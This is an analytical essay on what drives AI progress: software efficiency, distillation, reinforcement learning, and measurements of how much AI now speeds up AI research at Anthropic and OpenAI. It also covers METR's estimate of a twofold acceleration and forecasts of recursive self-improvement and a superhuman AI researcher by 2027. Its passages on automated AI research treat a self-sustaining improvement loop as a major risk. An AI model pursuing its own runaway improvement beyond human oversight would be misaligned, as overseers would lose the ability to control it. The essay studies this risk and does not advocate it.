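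Their result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have limited capacity, so what they learn matters more. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering the data at all works best. Patel and Han also argue that measures of efficiency understate the value of better designs, because much of that research made it possible to train very large models without training breaking down. Even so, theirs is the most direct test so far, and it supports Millidge's view.

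### Learning from other models

Developers can also use an existing model to produce training data for a new one. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train.

Suppose a large model takes 100 units of compute to train, and a slightly worse small model distilled from it takes 3. Producing the small model takes 103 units in total, although counting only its own training would suggest a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a known level of ability, but by itself it doesn't raise the highest level anyone has reached.

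Distillation helps explain why Scher's catch-up rates are so high. It can't explain all the software progress, since the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded distilled models and still found a 6-fold yearly gain. However, developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation, so the estimate may include some distilled models.

Synthetic data, which is any training data that a model generates, has more uses. For example, a model can turn a small collection of good text into many exercises. Patel and Han didn't test it, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much it has contributed to the gains at the leading companies.

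### Gains that are still unexplained

Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale-dependent innovations can't be the main reason for the improvement. Better data is a more likely cause, but he isn't sure that it's enough to explain the gains.

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, and Patel and Han studied only pretraining. The largest omission from this work is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers used it to create reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with 10 times the training compute, though they also need more inference compute.

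Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, because a model has to succeed some of the time before it can learn from its successes, and small models may almost never succeed. Forethought thinks this dependence is likely but says the evidence is inconclusive.

Some improvements don't fit into a measure of training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several, including the ability to use tools, handle images and read much longer documents. A model that can search a company's files is more useful than one that can't, even if its training was no more efficient.

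The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. A company might buy more chips and find that its chips do useful calculation only 40% of the time, down from 60%. If its engineers restore the figure to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But multiplying that by the growth in compute overstates the total gain, because the engineers only recovered what the company lost by expanding. This may be one reason AI companies' own estimates are high.

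The essay illustrates how the different gains combine with nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later Karpathy could match its results on a set of benchmarks for $73, a roughly 600-fold fall. The essay suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

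These factors are mostly informed guesses, chosen to show that the total is plausible. In this breakdown, each cause accounts for less than half of the doublings.

### What this means for the two explanations

People did nearly all of the research behind these gains, so runaway self-improvement can't have produced most of them. Distillation and synthetic data are partial exceptions, because they use one model's output to help train another. This is a feedback loop in the weakest sense, but people designed the methods and decided how to use them.

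The record also gives weaker support to efficiency pressure as an explanation than the headline rates suggest. If much of the measured gain came from using a few inventions in larger training runs, it depended on companies buying more compute, and a company that had kept its training runs small would have missed most of it. The record would be good evidence that scarcity leads researchers to find savings if a steady stream of new inventions had improved software several-fold every year.

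The evidence on data fits efficiency pressure better. Filtering web pages is a cheap way to get more from each unit of compute, and developers have kept finding better ways to do it. When a company pays experts billions of dollars to write new examples, it is instead buying more of another scarce input.

The million-fold growth in physical compute between 2014 and 2023 was probably the largest single cause of progress in that period, and it made many of the software gains possible. Competition can explain why companies spent so much, but they were expanding at least as much as economising. The efficiency-pressure explanation must therefore include both the race to build larger models and the search for savings.

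None of these studies can show what has driven progress since AI began doing a large share of the research. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition stop in 2023, and the other estimates use models released in 2025 or earlier.

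## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures vary widely because they measure different things, so they could all be true. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much code as in 2024, its researchers thought AI let them produce 4 times as much, and outside investigators estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

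### Code, agents and supervision

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its Claude Code agent in February 2025. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

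Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if Anthropic would never have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, the fixes were worth less to it than that engineer's time. Faster coding has also moved the delay to code review, because people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

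According to figures Anthropic published in September, the share of work Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This is a better sign of automation than the share of code Claude writes, because an engineer who checks every line can still be doing most of the thinking. But Claude didn't necessarily produce 26% of the progress, since people probably hand over the easiest work first.

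By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its staff worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each in a day uses about 3.1 agent-workdays. OpenAI's measure counts all running time equally, whether or not the agent makes progress.

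OpenAI's agents also needed a lot of steering. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

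In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that research inputs are changing quickly. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the claim would fit a rise from 0.02% to 2% as well as one from 0.5% to 50%. The growth does show that OpenAI finds agents useful, because it could have used that compute for experiments.

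### How good AI's research decisions are

AI is already very good at running experiments towards a goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the test doesn't show that Claude could make real training runs 52 times as fast.

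Agents have also run a whole research project, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

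AI's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview made better decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to make a bad choice. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, its models did better only about 20% of the time.

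Claude can often spot a mistake, but its overall judgement isn't yet better than the researchers'. If every decision resembled those in one of these two sets, Claude would do better than the researchers only if they made mistakes more than two-thirds of the time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this selection problem by giving people and models the same eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each person or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

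This is the best evidence against the view that choosing experiments will remain a human job. Experimental compute is scarce, and if the result carried over to a company's own research, the company could learn as much as before with less than half the compute. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a company's researchers also have to decide which problems deserve months of work and which results will hold up in a much larger training run.

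### Why a fourfold uplift doesn't mean fourfold progress

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the figure's meaning was unclear, because productivity "uplift" can refer to at least four things.

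| Meaning of uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful to the company |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff the company would need without AI |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | For example, the share of code that AI wrote |

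If an engineer spends a week on work that would have taken four weeks without AI, AI has sped up the engineer's current work fourfold. But if half of that work was tidying up that the engineer would otherwise have skipped, the company gained much less than three extra weeks of useful work. As with copies of an AI researcher, a staff four times as large is also less useful than one that works four times as fast.

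In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Even a real fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress by much less, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research estimates the effect in two steps:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

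speed of overall progress = 2/3 × speed of software progress + 1/3

If all researchers work 4 times as fast with the same compute, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of about 1.75.

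Redwood Research thought even this was far too high for Mythos Preview. It guessed a serial labour acceleration of 1.55, which in the same formula makes overall progress about 18% faster. The formula's exponents are also guesses. Redwood Research considers a range of 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on labour, and across that range a fourfold acceleration of labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

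Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift. Redwood Research thought a fivefold serial acceleration would be enough. The most likely reason for this gap is that Anthropic's poll didn't measure serial acceleration.

Thomas Kwa tried to avoid polls altogether in a July note for METR (2026), by working out uplift from the eightfold rise in code. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and they divide their time sensibly between coding and everything else, the simplest version of the model gives:

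uplift = 8^β

If coding took 40% of their time, the uplift is about 2.3. This estimate depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1, the uplift is 2.2, and with an elasticity of 2 it is still about 2.3. The quality of the code matters more. If the extra code is worth only as much as a fourfold increase in the old kind, the uplift falls to about 1.7. Kwa concluded that researchers' uplift was more than twofold, but others at METR disagreed.

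Better surveys and experiments also have problems. Surveys probably overestimate how much AI speeds up work, and METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. An experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI should be more reliable. But in February METR (2026) reported that 30–50% of the developers in its experiment were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because the experiment missed tasks on which AI helps most.

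### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

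METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, rather than asking how much AI helped each researcher. On the company's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Capability trends usually lag behind research, as METR (2026) noted in July, because they show a gain only after a company has built the model. METR reduced this lag by including models that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included these models.

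Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

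METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative to AI as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, though there were signs that it might soon.

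If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In Redwood Research's formula, a 1.8-fold speed-up requires roughly a fourfold serial acceleration of labour. So by October AI may have had the effect that Redwood had thought very unlikely for Mythos Preview that spring. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

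Anthropic's staff still seem to have overestimated the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If labour really were 12 times as fast, overall progress would be almost 3 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't give the company an equal gain.

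METR might also have overestimated the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which is where AI has improved most. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case "twice as fast" partly reflects a slow baseline. But the estimate covers a year of past progress, so it could understate the current pace if AI's contribution is still growing.

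The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust METR on the 80% figure. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

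Some evidence suggests that Anthropic hadn't been exaggerating. Its public report in August described a large but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

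### Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

AI can make research much faster without being able to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They use 6.5 for the number of ECI points a model gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of e. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

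For example, suppose software becomes twice as efficient, which adds about 4.5 points to the index (6.5 × ln 2). When the return to research is 1, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same pace, because the next improvements are harder to find. If each point raises research effort by 15.4%, compounded continuously, 4.5 points are just enough to double it.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The index had risen by about 16 points since coding agents arrived, so each point added:

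ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The three quantities multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

Several of these inputs are doubtful, and changing them one at a time shows how much they matter.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
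| The fourfold uplift applies only to labour, with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 | 15% | 5% |
| Labour uplift is 1.55, Redwood Research's own guess | 15% | 1.5% |

The second row uses Anson Ho's best guess for the rate of software progress, which raises the return to research to about 2.1. The loop would then already be strong enough. The other two changes make the loop much weaker, because experiments need compute, so a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that better software helps a model as much as the same increase in training compute would, which may be wrong if many improvements are scale-dependent.

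They think the gain per point has been rising lately, and the October polls offer a rough check. Reported uplift rose from 4-fold in March to 12-fold in October. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's own index rose by about 28.8 points a year after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If that pace continued, the index gained about 17 points between the polls:

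ln(12/4)/17 ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5%

So the polls don't show the gain per point increasing, even if we take the staff's answers at face value. For the result to reach 15%, the index would have to have risen by only about 7 points. The test is crude because the two polls were different surveys and Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

METR's finding is consistent with the conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The calculation assumes that staff and compute stop growing, whereas Anthropic's progress doubled while it could still add both. A loop with a strength of 0.56 also amplifies whatever the company adds. If extra staff make software 1% more efficient, the better AI eventually adds another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. AI could therefore more than double the effect of adding staff and compute,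 while progress still depended on adding them.

### A saving that fits both explanations

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how efficiency pressure and self-improvement can work together. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and gives them back to the models to improve further. This method needs a goal that a computer can measure, and lowering the cost of computing fits that requirement well.

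AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

Google had an ordinary financial reason to want these savings, since 0.7% of its computers are worth a lot of money. But AI found them, and with the kernel, Gemini models helped make Gemini cheaper to train. This feedback was real but tiny. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1% gain in training efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, and each point increases research effort by 9%, so the gain increases research effort by about 0.6%. The computers freed by better scheduling add to the feedback only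 if Google gives them to its AI researchers instead of its customers.

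## Whether progress has accelerated, and what forecasters expect

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, but this finding covers one company and one year. Public benchmark results, which go back further and include every major developer, show an earlier acceleration in 2024, when AI was still doing very little AI research.

### The acceleration of 2024

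Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

An estimate like this comes from fitting one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, and the result can depend heavily on the date. In Epoch AI's data, the best score was 109 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM), 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 127 in April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 154 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro). Straight lines between these points show progress slowing if the dividing date is March 2023, but speeding up if it is April 2024.

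| Where the break is placed | Points per year before | Points per year after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 8 | 17 |

If the break is placed at GPT-4, progress slows afterward. The best score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, and that year lowers the average rate of progress on whichever side of the break it falls. The early scores are also uncertain, and GLaM's could be anywhere from 89 to 116.

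Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test. The researchers took four measures of ability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so it's unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

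The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Time horizons have since grown even faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about 7 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means time horizons are growing 10-fold a year rather than 3.3-fold.

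Long time horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks take people several days. METR warns that its older set of tasks is unreliable above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. This range spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks and measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

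Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the models in the same order but turns steady progress into acceleration. If only the order means anything, both versions are equally valid. Claims of acceleration are therefore more convincing for particular skills, such as completing longer coding tasks, than for intelligence in general.

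### Why progress sped up in 2024

AI's help with research is the least likely cause of the acceleration. In a forum comment, Popst points out that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding agents made much difference to researchers.

Larger training runs don't seem to explain it either. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent gains had come largely without them. In under a year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, had risen from about 5% to 25%. On a benchmark of research-level mathematics, it had risen from about 10% to 25%.

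The remaining possible explanation is reasoning models and the reinforcement learning that produced them. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning and spent more inference compute on each question, and their models began to write out their reasoning. The trend lines can't show how much each change contributed.

The boost from reinforcement learning may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. Popst also suspects that companies are rapidly expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point.

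Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and increases that amount 10-fold a year, while its total training compute grows 4-fold a year. The share grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches about 40% after four years. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. Kinniment and colleagues' figure shows that growth in time horizons hadn't slowed by November 2026. That doesn't refute the argument, because the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027, and help from AI might hide it.

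Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and where companies have concentrated their efforts. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that METR acknowledges. For instance, few of them require a model to make good use of a limited resource, and none involve working with other agents. WeirdML does limit resources, which might be why it showed no acceleration.

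In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar case using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI research tasks that the company's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to assume benchmark gains carry over to a company's research. But the OpenAI data cover only a few months, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable figures.

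### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and people immediately disagreed about whether it marked a faster trend. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's own version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Forecasting AI Futures estimated from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

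Anthropic measured the acceleration by dividing the slope of the trend after a break by the slope before it.

| Where the break is placed | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

The slope before the break hardly changes, because it is based on many models. The slope after Opus 4.6 depends on little more than one jump, so it is very sensitive to when Anthropic announced the model. If Anthropic had waited another month, the same eight-point gain would have taken three months instead of two, making the rate a third lower.

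Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It didn't publish the details. A larger training run may also have contributed, since leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of bigger models. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, although that is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. If size was the main cause, progress might return to its earlier pace with later models.

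There were good reasons at the time to doubt that progress had accelerated. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Opus 4.6 had been slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below at 80%. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's old trend. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably came from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code. He also cited a graph by Naam that put Mythos close to the trend on the public index, but Forecasting AI Futures found that at least one score in the graph didn't match the published figure.

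Data on unreleased models later settled part of the argument. thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, Mythos could be a single step up in an otherwise steady trend. METR's 1.9-fold estimate also includes three stronger models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October. Anthropic's more cautious estimate was therefore about right, and its fourfold estimate was much too high.

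The cause of the acceleration may have changed. Human research apparently produced the jump in April, but METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly on what would happen if companies could no longer increase their compute and staff as quickly.

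| Account | If compute and staff keep growing at the same rate | If their growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research, under efficiency pressure | Progress stays fairly steady | Progress slows |
| AI amplifies what people and compute contribute | Progress speeds up as AI improves, then levels off | Progress slows too |
| The loop sustains itself | Progress keeps accelerating | Progress keeps accelerating |

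In the middle account, the feedback loop can't sustain itself, but it can still accelerate progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, estimated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop makes progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, compared with 1.25 times at a strength of 0.2. If the loop had strengthened from 0.2 to 0.56, progress would therefore have sped up about 1.8-fold with no faster growth in staff or compute, which is close to what METR measured at Anthropic. If growth in staff and compute then halved, the pace of progress would halve too.

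METR's evidence counts against the first account, at least in its simplest form, because Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't start growing faster. But other inputs may have grown faster, including the compute that runs AI researchers. No company has yet provided a clear test of the other two accounts, because compute is still growing quickly.

### What researchers expected in 2025

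METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave it a 20% chance. Tripling the rate means fitting three years of growth into one, so if effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year.

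By October 2026, METR would not have been surprised to learn that Anthropic's progress was three times as fast as before. This assessment used a different measure and covered only one company, so it doesn't settle the question. But an outcome that most of these forecasters thought unlikely was already plausible three years before the deadline.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

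Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen unreleased systems and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and have a reason to impress investors. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. The *TasteVal* results have since weakened the case for that view.

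We can't infer much about AI researchers in general from the proportions, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The reasons people gave are more informative. One company researcher thought that if the time-horizon trend was real, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that 40-hour tasks were five doublings away. Five doublings from September 2025 would end in August 2028 if each took 7 months, or in March 2027 if each took 3.6 months. METR measured 27 hours in November 2026, just over half a doubling short of 40, so the March 2027 date looks much more accurate.

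### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development in 2027. The group has revised its forecasts several times since. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that in December 2025 the group's model forecast autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

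*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was his judgement, after Opus 4.6 greatly impressed him, that such an AI would need a time horizon of one year at 80% success, instead of three.

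That judgement shows the weakness of forecasting from time horizons. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They therefore began to prefer forecasts based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They extrapolate the doubling time of uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. If AI makes engineers 4 times as fast, one more doubling makes them 7 times as fast, since 3 becomes 6.

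Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that would make a company prefer having the AI and no human researchers to having a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

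They used several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude does with little supervision | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
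| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The straight-line method doesn't assume that progress will accelerate any further. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent pace, people could stop being necessary for AI research in 2027, even without runaway progress beforehand.

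Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. One method extends employees' reports of their own productivity, which METR considered very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues say METR's heavily redacted report was the biggest single influence on their new forecasts.

The February date is especially doubtful. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, but even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up leaves the model's most extreme scenarios. A result this surprising may mean that the model is wrong, and if so, the remaining runs are a poor guide too. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the model's forecast moved later. They published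 quickly and hadn't reached firm conclusions about why the model had failed.

METR's estimate could also be too high. At the low end of its range, progress became 1.3 times as fast, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is much closer to what forecasters had expected.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close existed by the end of 2028. After Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures had already given roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028.

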